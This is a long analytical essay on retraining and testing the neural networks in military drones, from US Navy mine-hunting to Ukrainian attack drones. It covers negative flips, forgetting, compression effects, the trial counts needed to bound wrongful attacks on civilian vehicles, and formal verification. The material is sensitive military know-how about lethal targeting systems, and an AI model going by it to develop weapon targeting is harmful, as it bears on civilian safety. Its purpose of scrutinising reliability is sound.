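The officials and the company agree about deployment, but the retraining figure comes only from Domino. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino for options to counter Iranian mines* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Domino's chief operating officer as saying that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in the Strait of Hormuz "in a week rather than a year". He was describing what the Navy could do, not something it had done, and a Navy spokesman had no immediate comment. Domino has a commercial interest in the figure, since the Navy gave it $16.5 million in 2025 and a contract worth up to $99.7 million in 2026.

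All four figures measure time, and none shows whether the new networks found more mines or how much of the week was spent on testing. DIU officials told Bloomberg that the software had halved search times and that missions needed ten fewer sailors. These savings are useful, but a search could also be faster because the network missed some mines.

Project AMMO's drones are not autonomous weapons, which limits what the project's speed shows about updating such weapons. If an update makes the network mistake fish traps for mines, a sailor will probably notice. A mine that the network fails to mark is more dangerous, because sailors may never look closely at that image. On the hypothetical attack drone, nobody reviews anything before the strike. The Navy already wants to use the tools for more than finding mines. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reported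 that the project's scope was expanding, and officials had told Bloomberg that they were exploring how to identify enemy ships and planes.

Ukraine updates its networks under more pressure, but has published fewer figures. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies were training small networks on small datasets, partly because small networks run on cheap chips and partly because engineers can retrain them quickly. The data came from the companies' own battlefield operations, social media and the defence ministry. According to DroneXL (2026), the ministry announced in March 2026 that partner companies could train their networks on its battlefield data without the data leaving its control.

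One of the companies, The Fourth Law, makes a small attack drone whose onboard computer steers it for the last 500 metres. Its network learned to recognise vehicles, tanks and flying objects from hours of combat footage, and the company flies test drones every day, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). In a test NPR watched, a pilot selected a moving car and the drone followed it without further help. Because a human chose the target, this drone is not an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

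Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Smart weapons* that more than 70 AI and computer-vision systems are in use, and it wants such software on every front-line drone. The ministry also claims that AI-guided strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Ukrainian AI-Enabled Drone Strikes Have Jumped 10-Fold This Year, MoD Says*. In the ministry's trials, each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it. A task like this measures whether a drone finds its target, but testers would have to include non-targets, such as tractors, to learn whether it leaves them alone.

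Many of these systems may need little retraining. The Kyiv Independent describes the common "last-mile" software as fairly simple machine vision that tracks whatever object the pilot clicked. A tracker that only follows a patch of the image does not have to recognize a tank, so new camouflage affects it less. Weapons that find or classify targets themselves have the greatest need for constant updates, and a bad update to them could also do the most harm.

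### Negative flips

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Suppose engineers retrain the hypothetical drone's network to recognise tanks covered with nets and welded cages, then run the old and new networks on the same 10,000 test pictures.

| | New network right | New network wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 8,900 | 300 | 9,200 |
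| Old network wrong | 500 | 300 | 800 |
| Total | 9,400 | 600 | 10,000 |

Accuracy has risen from 92% to 94%, but half of the new network's 600 mistakes are ones that the old network did not make. The accuracy figures alone could not have revealed this, because they depend only on the difference between the two kinds of flip:

new accuracy − old accuracy = (500 − 300) / 10,000 = 2%

The result would be the same with no negative flips and 200 positive ones, or with 600 negative flips and 800 positive ones, which is the most that these two accuracies allow. Engineers have to compare the networks picture by picture to find out how many flips of each kind there were.

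Suppose 6,000 of the pictures show tanks and armoured personnel carriers, and 4,000 show trucks, cars and tractors. If 240 of the 300 negative flips and only 50 of the 500 positive flips involve civilian vehicles, the new network gets 190 fewer civilian vehicles right. Its accuracy on them falls by 4.75 percentage points, while its accuracy on military vehicles rises by 6.5. The fall doesn't show in the overall figure, where a missed tank and a misread tractor each count as one mistake.

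Most of these 240 mistakes would not lead to an attack. A tractor that the network labels as a car is safe, and so is one that it labels as a tank with a score of 0.70, because the drone requires at least 0.90 to attack. Suppose the old network labelled 40 of the civilian vehicles as military with a score of at least 0.90. The new network corrects 10 of these errors but adds 60, bringing the total to 90. The update improved accuracy but raised the share of civilian vehicles that could draw an attack from 1% to 2.25%.

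The drone also requires ten such frames in a row, but this offers only some protection. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network that mistakes a tractor for a tank in one frame will often do so in the next nine. The test pictures may also include too few civilian vehicles. Civilian vehicles make up 40% of the pictures, but RFE/RL reports that Ukrainian drones have attacked trucks on roads that civilians also use, where civilian vehicles might far outnumber tanks.

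It makes no difference to the driver of the tractor whether the mistake is new or old, so counting dangerous errors is enough to judge the network alone. Flips also matter, however, because the people who use the drone have adapted to the old network's mistakes. Suppose 30 of the old network's 40 dangerous errors on the test pictures occurred at dusk, and crews learned not to launch then, which left 10. A third network makes 25 dangerous errors on the same pictures, 5 at dusk and 20 in midday dust. Crews who keep their old habit now face 20 dangerous errors instead of 10, although the network has improved. They could see from a list of the flips which habit to change.

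Negative flips arise partly because retraining moves almost every weight, as the CACE principle would suggest, and training only pushes down the average loss. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, treated flips as a problem in their own right and proposed a way to reduce them in image classification. Engineers already had a technique called distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an old one's scores, but ordinary distillation also copies the old network's mistakes. The method from Yan and colleagues, focal distillation, gives more weight to pictures that the old network got right. In simplified form, the new network's loss is

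L = L_labels + λ · Σ m(x) · d(new(x), old(x))

Here L_labels is the ordinary loss, d measures how far the two networks' scores for picture x are apart, and m(x) is larger if the old network classified x correctly. The number λ sets how strongly the training favours agreement. Yan and colleagues also found that imitating an ensemble, meaning several networks whose outputs are combined, reduced the flips further without affecting the new network's accuracy.

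Focal distillation acts only on pictures in the training data, so it offers no guarantee for a vehicle that neither network was trained on. It also relies on the old answers still being correct. If the enemy has started to move troops in vans, engineers would have to relabel the vans before training, or the new network would be trained to keep an answer that is now wrong.

Later papers have extended the idea. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes robustness negative flips, in which an updated network fails on a deliberately altered input that the old network would have handled. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because the updated network might misclassify a slightly altered picture of a truck but still classify the original correctly. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) addresses the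 margin, which is the gap between the score for the right class and the highest score for a wrong one. If a network gives "tank" 0.48 and "tractor" 0.45, a slight change in the weights can reverse their order, which is much less likely with scores of 0.95 and 0.03. None of these methods was designed for weapons, and a low overall flip rate could still include 60 tractors that the updated network newly misclassifies.

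### Forgetting earlier skills

Retraining can also erase a whole skill, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. If engineers continue training the drone's existing network only on winter pictures, each step changes the weights to reduce the loss on those pictures alone. The weights may drift until the network can no longer recognise tanks in tall summer grass.

The usual remedy is to mix old pictures into the new training data, so that the program minimises

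L = L_winter + λ · L_summer

A larger λ protects the summer skill but slows the learning of the winter one. The method only works if the engineers still have the old pictures. In Ukraine, companies that train on the ministry's data cannot take the data away, so they depend on the ministry to keep old pictures available for later updates.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also warn that if developers keep adjusting a weapon for one theatre of war, it can perform worse in places that it was trained for but never tested in. The Navy would run this risk if it retrained its Baltic drones for the Strait of Hormuz and later sent them back to the Baltic. A Navy commander told Verdict that Project AMMO's new models "were trained against an expanded threat environment", which suggests that engineers kept the old threats and added new ones.

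Forgetting shows up as many negative flips only if the test set still includes the old conditions. If a team replaces summer pictures with winter ones in both the training and test sets, it will see accuracy rise and will not notice the forgetting until spring.

Armed forces can instead keep a separate network for each season or region. This approach suits the small networks that Ukraine prefers, because a small network can learn fewer skills and takes little time to train. However, the armed forces then have more versions to track, and a technician could install the wrong one, such as the summer network in winter.

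### Changed behaviour after compression

Compressing a network to run on the drone's chip changes it slightly, and the same procedure can affect one version differently from the next.

In the earlier example of quantisation, the largest weight in a layer was 0.5, which made each rounding step about 0.00394. Suppose retraining raises that weight to 2 and leaves the others unchanged. Each step is now 2 / 127, or about 0.01575, so the chip stores every weight in the layer four times as coarsely. A weight of 0.1234, which used to become 0.1220, now becomes 0.1260. A weight of 0.006, which used to become 0.0079, now becomes zero, which removes the connection.

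Rounding is again most likely to change the result for pictures that score close to a limit. Accuracy may fall more for rare vehicles than for common ones if the network recognises the rare ones through a few small weights, because rounding removes those weights.

Engineers can remedy this by using a separate scale for each group of weights, or by simulating the rounding during training so that the network learns to tolerate it. They can also compare the old and new networks in compressed form on the actual chip, since comparing the uncompressed networks would miss any flip that appears only after rounding.

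### Equally accurate models that differ on unusual inputs

Two networks can score the same on every available test and still behave differently in the field. Training starts from random weights and usually shuffles the pictures, so two runs on the same data produce different networks. Two networks that are each 94% accurate may agree on every picture, or they may disagree on as many as 12% of them if they have no mistakes in common.

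The larger differences arise on pictures unlike those in the test set. Suppose nearly every tank in the training data is green and nearly every tractor is red. One network might learn to rely on the vehicle's shape and another on its colour. Both would do well on test pictures with the same colour pattern, but the second would mistake a green tractor for a tank, while the first would classify it correctly. RFE/RL suggests that in Ukraine, forest-green paint and the "Z" that Russian forces put on their vehicles would be obvious cues for a network.

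Geert De Cubber, a specialist at Belgium's Military Academy, told RFE/RL that a network trained on military buses should not extend what it has learned to school buses. But engineers do want some generalisation, since a network that recognised only the buses in its training data would be useless. Accuracy on ordinary test pictures does not show how far a particular network generalises.

Retraining therefore involves some luck, even when nothing has gone wrong. A team can reduce the role of luck by training several candidate networks and testing them on pictures where the usual cues conflict, such as green tractors and white tanks. It can also run them on unlabelled pictures from the front and have people examine those on which the candidates' outputs differ. This takes far less work than labelling every picture, but it misses any mistake that all the candidates share.

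### The case for updating quickly

The argument for updating fielded models depends on the battlefield changing faster than a weapon's usual maintenance schedule. The example of the striped trucks supports this, as does Project AMMO, whose engineers once had to wait for hardware maintenance before they could install new software. But public sources contain hardly any measurements of how fast accuracy falls. Some weapons may need a new network every month, while others, such as a radar-seeking drone with no trained network, need none.

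Retraining usually restores lost accuracy for the conditions that engineers add to the training data, as long as they have enough correctly labelled pictures. But an enemy who can repaint a truck faster than engineers can collect thousands of photographs and retrain a network will always be ahead. Faster updates shorten the time that each new paint pattern works, but the enemy can keep changing patterns. Adding a thermal camera might help more than any number of updates to the weights.

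Another premise is that the slower side loses. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that "we must outperform Russia in every technological cycle", according to DroneXL. The US Navy adopted a similar goal in July 2026. It wants to keep its Mean Time to Effect, a new measure that Domino describes as the time from raw data to an operational effect, shorter than its adversaries'. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that a country that refused to use AI in its decisions would lose to an enemy that used it, because people need minutes or hours where machines need microseconds.

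Azhnyuk's argument is about how quickly a weapon decides, not how quickly engineers replace its network. A drone with a two-month-old network still decides in a fraction of a second. Fedorov's point is more relevant to updates. It gives a good reason to speed up data collection, labelling and delivery, but a weaker one to shorten testing, because a side gains nothing by quickly installing a worse network. If updates were judged only by how long they take, time saved by shortening testing would count as much as time saved on the other steps.

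Fast updates can also protect civilians. If a network is known to mistake ambulances for armoured vehicles, every week before the correction puts people at risk. The Patriot battery at Dhahran failed while its corrected software was still on the way. This seems to me a stronger argument for speed than the one about competition. However, it applies only to correcting known faults, and crews can sometimes stop using the weapon until the correction arrives.

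### The case for holding a version fixed

Opponents of frequent updates point out that test results apply to the version tested. If a team has flown one version for hundreds of hours, installing a new weights file puts part of that evidence in doubt. But the evidence also goes out of date when the software stays the same, because the battlefield changes.

They also point out that an update can break something nobody thought to check, as in the examples of flips and forgetting. Comparing the old and new versions picture by picture would catch many of these failures. Crews could also return to the old version, but only after somebody noticed a problem, and a drone that destroys itself in the attack may leave no record of what its camera saw.

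The simplest regression tests are quick enough for the battlefield, because computers can run 10,000 stored pictures through a network in minutes. The further premise that proper testing takes too long is more plausible for flight trials, and for dangerous errors so rare that testers need a great many trials to detect them.

Finally, crews can work around faults they know about, for example by avoiding dusk or keeping the drone away from farmland. But somebody has to find the faults and tell the crews, and the enemy can learn them too. Once Russian forces find a paint pattern that defeats a network, it will keep working until the network changes.

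Neither case justifies a single update speed for all weapons. A one-week update may be reasonable for a mine-hunting drone whose images go to sailors. It is harder to defend for a drone that attacks without confirmation, unless its developers can check for new errors on civilian vehicles in that time.

One compromise is to install both networks and let the drone attack only when both classify the vehicle as a target with a score of at least 0.90. In the example with 10,000 pictures, the old network mistook 40 civilian vehicles for targets and the new one 90, but only 30 of these errors were common to both and would remain. However, the old network often fails to recognise the tanks with nets and cages that prompted the update, so it can also block attacks on them.

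## How much testing a new version needs

Suppose engineers have retrained the hypothetical drone's network, and testers want to know how often the new version would attack a civilian vehicle. Even if they see no such attack in trials, the true rate may still be above zero. The number of trials determines how high it could plausibly be, and a weapon that gets a new network every month needs a great many trials.

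### Clean trials and the limit they support

Let one trial be an encounter with one civilian vehicle, from the moment it comes into view until the drone has flown past. The testers fly without a warhead and record whether the drone would have attacked. If p is the chance of that error in each encounter, the chance of n trials in a row without one is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would be only 5% likely:

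e^(−np) = 0.05, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n

Testers therefore need about 30,000 trials without an error to show that the drone wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles. A drone with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 or worse would pass this test at most one time in 20. A drone that passes isn't necessarily 95% likely to meet the limit, because that also depends on what people knew about the drone beforehand.

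If one error occurs, the testers use the probability of seeing at most one, e^(−np) × (1 + np), which falls to 5% when np is about 4.74, so the drone needs about 47,000 trials. The testers have to choose that number in advance. If they plan 30,000 trials and add 17,000 only after an error, a drone whose true error rate is right at the limit gets two chances and passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If engineers retrain the network to remove the error, they have made a new version, and its trials can't be added to the old count.

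A drone that meets the limit can still fail the test. With a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of 30,000 clean trials. Developers who want a three-in-four chance of passing need a true rate of roughly 1 in 100,000, ten times lower than the test can demonstrate.

If a test drone meets 20 civilian vehicles per flight hour, and ten drones each fly five hours a day, the trials take this long:

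| | Trials | Flight hours | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One version, no error | 30,000 | 1,500 | 30 |
| One version, one error | 47,000 | 2,350 | 47 |
| Twelve monthly versions, no errors | 360,000 | 18,000 | 360 |

Each version would finish its trials about when its replacement arrived. Bad versions need much less testing because they fail early. If a network wrongly attacked 2.25% of civilian vehicles, testers would see the first error after 44 encounters on average.

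### How war and updates break the assumptions

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials are independent, the test conditions match those of use, and the system stays the same.

Trials are independent if an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Frames from the same video are not independent, so testers who film 300 tractors for 100 frames each have 30,000 pictures but little more than 300 trials, which support a limit of only 1 in 100. Separate flights can be linked too, because ten drones over the same village on the same afternoon all film in the same light and dust. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated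 Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for correlation by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the chance that the software fails again straight after a failure. In war, linked errors also cause harm in bursts, so a unit that launches 50 drones into unfamiliar dust could make several wrong attacks in an hour after months without any.

A mismatch in conditions can change the error rate far more than an update does. Suppose the drone wrongly attacks 1 in 50,000 civilian vehicles in clear air and 1 in 500 in dust. If 1% of the test encounters took place in dust, the measured rate is

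0.99/50,000 + 0.01/500 ≈ 1 in 25,000

If 40% of encounters at the front take place in dust, the rate there is about 1 in 1,200. People also change what the camera sees. If farmers started hanging nets over their tractors to protect them from drones, images that never appeared in the trials would become common.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that engineers have no method for calculating a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. A bridge designer can allow for uncertainty by building for twice the expected load, but software has no equivalent of load. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* (Regan and Davidovic, 2023) concludes that armed forces should repeat some of the testing whenever an AI-enabled weapon moves to a new operational environment.

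The last assumption fails with every update. According to Littlewood and Strigini, there is no limit to how much less reliable a bad fix can make a program, and the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure. If drones kept learning in operation, each would become a separate version that nobody had tested.

### Failure rates too low to test

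Safety engineers ran into this problem long before anyone put neural networks in weapons. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that must have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. At that limit, the mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers who run one copy until it fails should expect to wait over a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, they should still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

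Finding and fixing bugs does not avoid the wait, because the bugs that remain are the ones that rarely cause failures. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which removing six bugs cut one program's chance of failing on each input from 98% to under 0.1%. They estimated that if the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years.

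Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion in a different way. If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing are even. Even odds of a billion hours without failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free running first. They accepted that some software, such as the programs in American telephone switches, is very reliable, but engineers knew this only after many copies had run for years. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) likewise noted that predicting very low accident rates for self-driving cars from road tests alone would take an infeasible number of miles.

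The drone's reliability target is much lower. At 20 encounters per hour, an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means one wrong attack per 500 flight hours, which Butler and Finelli would class as low reliability. Testing can establish that rate once. The classic argument becomes relevant for a large fleet. If an army launches 10,000 of these drones a month and each meets 20 civilian vehicles, the same error rate means about 20 wrong attacks a month. Fewer than one a month requires a rate under 1 in 200,000, and demonstrating that rate takes 600,000 error-free trials per version.

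In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who credited them with setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. They had not set one, because the limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing someone will pay for.

### When the old version's record may count

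Standard statistical methods restart the count of encounters from zero after any change to a system or its use, as *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains. Discarding the old record every month seems wasteful. If the old network passed 100,000 encounters without a failure, and the new one differs only because engineers added pictures of tanks with cages, the old record ought to be some evidence of how the new network will perform.

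An assessor can use Bayesian statistics to include older evidence. They give each possible error rate a probability before the trials, then update these probabilities with the results. But nobody can justify a complete set of starting probabilities. In conservative Bayesian methods, the assessor therefore makes only a few statements that they can defend, and reports the least favourable answer from all the sets of starting probabilities that fit those statements.

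That answer can be very unfavourable without new trials. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, work out the case in which the assessor knows the old system's error rate exactly. If it is 1 in 10,000, and the assessor is 95% confident that the new version is no worse, the expected error rate of the new version could be as high as

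1 − (1 − 0.0001) × 0.95 ≈ 5%

The reason is that the remaining 5% of doubt includes the possibility that the network attacks every civilian vehicle it meets. A few trials in which it meets civilian vehicles and doesn't attack them would rule out a network that bad.

With more trials, the old record becomes useful. Suppose it is so long that nobody doubts that the old network's rate is 1 in 100,000 or better. The assessor is 90% confident that the new network is no worse, however good the old one may be. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% chance that the new network errs once in 100,000 encounters and a 10% chance that it errs just over once in 10,000. (A much worse network would be easier for the trials to expose.) After n clean trials of the new version, the confidence that it meets the 1 in 10,000 limit is

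0.9a / (0.9a + 0.1b), where a = (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ and b = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

Confidence that starts at 90% reaches 95% after about 8,300 trials without a failure, compared with 30,000 when starting from zero. The two 95% figures are not quite equivalent, because the one from 8,300 trials is a degree of belief and the one from 30,000 describes the test. The formula, derived by Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, assumes that the old version has an unlimited record without failures, so a real record would give somewhat less confidence.

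| Starting confidence that the new version is no worse | Clean trials needed to reach 95% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 95% confidence needs no trials, so the source of that confidence matters. One possible source is a history of good updates. By a formula that Littlewood and Strigini use for development methods, n successes in n attempts give an expected chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next attempt succeeds. Eight harmless updates would support 90%, and 18 would support 95%. But the team would need large trials to know that each of these updates was harmless, and an update for a new camera may have little in common with eight earlier updates that added pictures.

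The words "however good the old one may be" also matter, because if the assessor can say only that new versions in general beat old ones 90% of the time, more failure-free evidence about the old network can eventually lower confidence in the new one. An exceptionally good network is hard to match. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues think the stronger statement, which includes those words, is often justified for deliberate safety improvements. Their clearest example is adding an independent safety monitor to a system, so that every dangerous failure of the new system would also have been a failure of the old one.

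Retraining can cause negative flips, where the new network gets wrong what the old one got right. One compromise is to let the drone attack only when both networks approve. The old network would then also have approved any attack the drone made on a civilian vehicle, so the old record on wrong attacks still applies almost entirely. The main remaining doubt is whether running two networks disturbs something else, for example by slowing the chip so that the tracker receives images late.

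Littlewood and colleagues show that taking the old system's probabilities as the starting point for the new one is too optimistic, even if the new system is certain to be better. Suppose there was a 10% chance that the old network had a flaw that caused an error in one encounter in ten, and the update can only have reduced that error rate to one in 1,000. A run of 1,000 clean trials practically rules out the severe flaw but not the milder one, which an assessor who reused the old probabilities would overlook.

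Reliability is harder to assess if the software fails during the trials. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) finds that, if the assessor has specified too few prior beliefs about the software, any failure counts in the worst-case calculation as very strong evidence that the software almost always fails. Specifying those beliefs in more detail prevents this, but gives the assessor more to justify.

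### Stored pictures, simulation and silent trials

Flight trials are slow, so developers look for faster evidence, and the fastest is a regression test on stored pictures. If the new network makes no new dangerous error on 4,000 independent pictures of civilian vehicles, the 3/n rule puts the rate of new dangerous errors below about 1 in 1,300 for vehicles like these. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show that the rate is anywhere near as low as 1 in 10,000. The test also becomes less reliable with reuse. If a team tries several networks each month and keeps the one that does best on the same pictures, it gradually selects networks that suit those pictures. Adding new pictures and keeping some hidden from the engineers reduces this effect.

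Testers can add to a stored collection by altering the inputs in it. *The comparative ethics of artificial-intelligence methods for military applications* (Rowe, 2022) describes fuzzing, in which testers try small variants of inputs they have already tested and look for unusual effects. For the drone, they might darken a picture of a tractor or add dust. Fuzzing is good at finding errors, but testers can't count a thousand variants of one tractor as a thousand independent trials.

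Simulation goes further by generating whole encounters. A simulator might run 3 million overnight, and if none produced an error, the error rate in the simulated world would be below 1 in a million. The real rate could be much higher if, for instance, the simulator renders dust poorly. To validate the simulator, testers can fly 1,000 real encounters, recreate each one in the simulator and compare the drone's decisions. Even if all 1,000 pairs match, simulated and real decisions could differ in up to 1 in 330 encounters. On this evidence alone, simulation cannot establish an error rate as low as 1 in 10,000, however many encounters it runs.

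Littlewood and Strigini similarly observed in 2011 that fast computers had made very long simulated tests practical, but that the main doubt had moved to whether the test equipment and the program that judges the results were correct. Simulation is still valuable for finding faults in situations too rare or dangerous to stage. Regan and Davidovic prefer data from actual conditions when the risks of deploying a weapon are especially high.

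Running the new network silently beside the old one tests it in the real world instead of an artificial one. Both receive the same pictures, but only the old network can affect the drone, and the software records what the new one would have done. If 50 reconnaissance drones that already fly five hours a day carried the new network this way, they would encounter 5,000 civilian vehicles a day, or 30,000 in six days, with no extra flights and no risk of a wrong attack by the new version.

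In a silent trial, the new network runs alongside the old one without controlling the drone, and someone still has to establish what each vehicle was. Reviewing only the encounters in which the networks disagree avoids most of that work but misses the errors they share. The old network also affects which pictures the camera takes. If the new one would have turned towards a tractor that the old one ignored, the trial doesn't show what it would have done at close range. Attack drones are poorly suited to silent trials unless they transmit their records before impact. Reconnaissance drones used for the trial must carry the same camera and chip as the attack drones, or the trial tests a different version.

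### Failures that appeared only on public roads

Self-driving cars offer the largest public record of neural networks controlling dangerous machines. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, uses it to argue for more physical testing of AI in weapons. Missy Cummings is an engineering professor and a former US Navy fighter pilot. She sorts crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four kinds:

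| Cause | Share of crashes | Did designers anticipate it? |
|---|---|---|
| Possible false detection | 50% | No |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% | No |
| Missed detection | 10% | Yes |
| Planning mistake | 7% | Yes |

In the first group, a car braked hard for an obstacle that did not exist, and the vehicle behind ran into it. Human drivers are hit from behind in only about 30% of their crashes. Cummings writes that the cause of the false detections is unknown, though there is some evidence that shadows play a part.

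Her main example of the second group is an accident in San Francisco in late 2023. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a self-driving Cruise car. The Cruise car had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier but sped up. It braked when it detected her but still hit her, then failed to register that she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while moving to the kerb. A pedestrian-detection test would not have exposed this, because the car did detect her at first.

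Cummings concludes that no AI system that learns from data can mature through simulation alone, and that governments should pay for physical test ranges, perhaps together with companies. The figures support her first conclusion better than her second. Designers found the unexpected failures on public streets, where other people did things that nobody had planned. Staff choose most of what happens on a test range, so tests there would reveal only some of these failures. Silent trials over a real front are more like testing on public roads.

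The percentages are shares of crashes, so they do not show how often the cars crashed per mile. Failures that designers anticipated may also be rare partly because the designers worked to prevent them. Even so, 83% of the crashes had causes that the design work had not covered. Commercial aviation solved early problems with automation in the 1990s partly by sharing accident reports. Armed forces have less chance of learning about unanticipated causes from one another because, as Cummings notes, they rarely share information about battlefield problems.

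### Reliability for a particular crew and place

All these methods are meant to measure a version's error rate. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an article on military ethics, objects that a weapon has no reliability apart from its user and setting. A rifle that rarely jams in a temperate forest may jam often in a sandy desert, though less often if a trained marine keeps clearing out the sand. Similarly, missiles that home in on radar predictably fly to the strongest signal, so a user who fires one where civilian and military transmitters operate together has made a mistake, even though the missile works as designed.

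The objection to a single score for all uses is valid, and the dust example above shows how misleading such a score can be. Trials are still necessary, though. If the error rate differs between farmland, towns, snow, dust and dusk, testers need a limit for each. At 30,000 trials per setting, that requires 150,000 trials per version, and differences between crews add more. The alternative is to forbid the drone's use wherever nobody has tested it.

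Restricting use can also make a high error rate tolerable. The same article suggests that an autonomous weapon might clear an enemy trench without human oversight if its users confine it to that place and a short period, much as artillery may shell a purely military position without judging each shell separately. The risk to civilians depends on the error rate multiplied by the number of encounters. Suppose the drone meets 20 civilian vehicles during an hour's flight along a road and wrongly attacks 1 in 10,000 of those it meets. On average, it makes one wrong attack in 500 flights. Over a fortified area where it meets one civilian vehicle in 200 flights, it could wrongly attack 1 in 100 and still average only one wrong attack in 20,000 flights. A team could show that the error rate is below 1 in 100 with only 300 trials without an error, or 15 flight hours, and could repeat that test every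 month.

For other dangerous systems, Littlewood and Strigini likewise recommended designing the surroundings so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, no one could assume that safety-critical software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms.

An army could also start with a narrow use and widen it as the clean record grows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2021) develops the mathematics of this approach for self-driving cars, and Regan and Davidovic favour gradual deployment of AI-enabled weapons. Strigini (2025) adds that high confidence in a second, weaker safety claim limits the risk before much experience exists. But a car company usually learns of a crash, whereas an army may never find out what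 a drone hit behind enemy lines, so its record may look clean only because reports are missing.

Relying on tight limits also requires evidence that civilians are absent. By the 3/n rule, observers would have to watch the area for the equivalent of 600 flights without seeing a civilian vehicle to show that fewer than one flight in 200 would meet one. That result could be out of date within a day if families returned to a village. The count leaves out soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender, whom the law also protects and who may be most numerous where the fighting is. The drone must stay inside the area too. If jamming causes errors in its satellite positioning, or an officer enlarges the box on the map to include a road, the drone could fly over civilian traffic with a network that testers approved on 300 trials.

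## What can be proved about a network or enforced around it

Trials cover only the encounters that testers stage, and every new version needs more trials. Formal verification instead tries to prove mathematically that a network behaves in a certain way for every input in a stated range. Engineers can also leave the network unproved and add a runtime monitor, a simple program that takes control when the weapon is about to break a set limit. Both methods need requirements that engineers can write down in numbers, which is easy for "stay inside this box" but hard for "never attack a civilian vehicle."

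### A proof for a network with two neurons

Suppose the hypothetical drone films a tractor, and engineers want to prove that no moderate change in brightness could make the drone attack it. Let x be the change in brightness, from −1 for the darkest picture they consider to 1 for the brightest. A toy network passes x to two units, or neurons, and combines their outputs a and b into a score for "tank":

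a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x)

score = 0.4 + 0.3a + 0.3b

The drone attacks when the score is 0.90 or higher, so the proof must show that the score stays below 0.90 for every x from −1 to 1. Testing individual values of x cannot prove this, because there are infinitely many.

The verifier, the program that searches for a proof, first calculates how large each unit's output can get. Both a and b lie between 0 and 1, so the score cannot exceed 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.3 = 1.0. This limit is too high to prove the property, but it isn't a counterexample, because no picture makes both a and b equal 1.

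The verifier therefore splits the range into two cases. If x is zero or more, b is zero and the score is at most 0.7. If x is negative, a is zero and the score is again at most 0.7. The two cases cover the whole range, so the property holds.

Suppose retraining raises the weight on a from 0.3 to 0.55. The limit in the first case becomes 0.95. The verifier tests x = 1, confirms that the score reaches 0.95, and returns the brightest picture as a counterexample.

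Tighter bounds can make a split unnecessary. For x between −1 and 1, a is never above (1 + x)/2 and b is never above (1 − x)/2. With the original weights, x cancels out:

score ≤ 0.4 + 0.3 · (1 + x)/2 + 0.3 · (1 − x)/2 = 0.7

Good bounds matter because there can be far too many cases to check one by one. Each unit of this type is either on or off, so a network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

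### From collision avoidance to image recognition

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units, whereas earlier specialised tools had handled only a single layer of 10 to 20. The researchers proved, for example, that the networks always report "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never do so if it is close and on a collision course.

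Katz and colleagues also showed that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their tool still worked because it could skip many of the units and split only the ones that mattered for the property.

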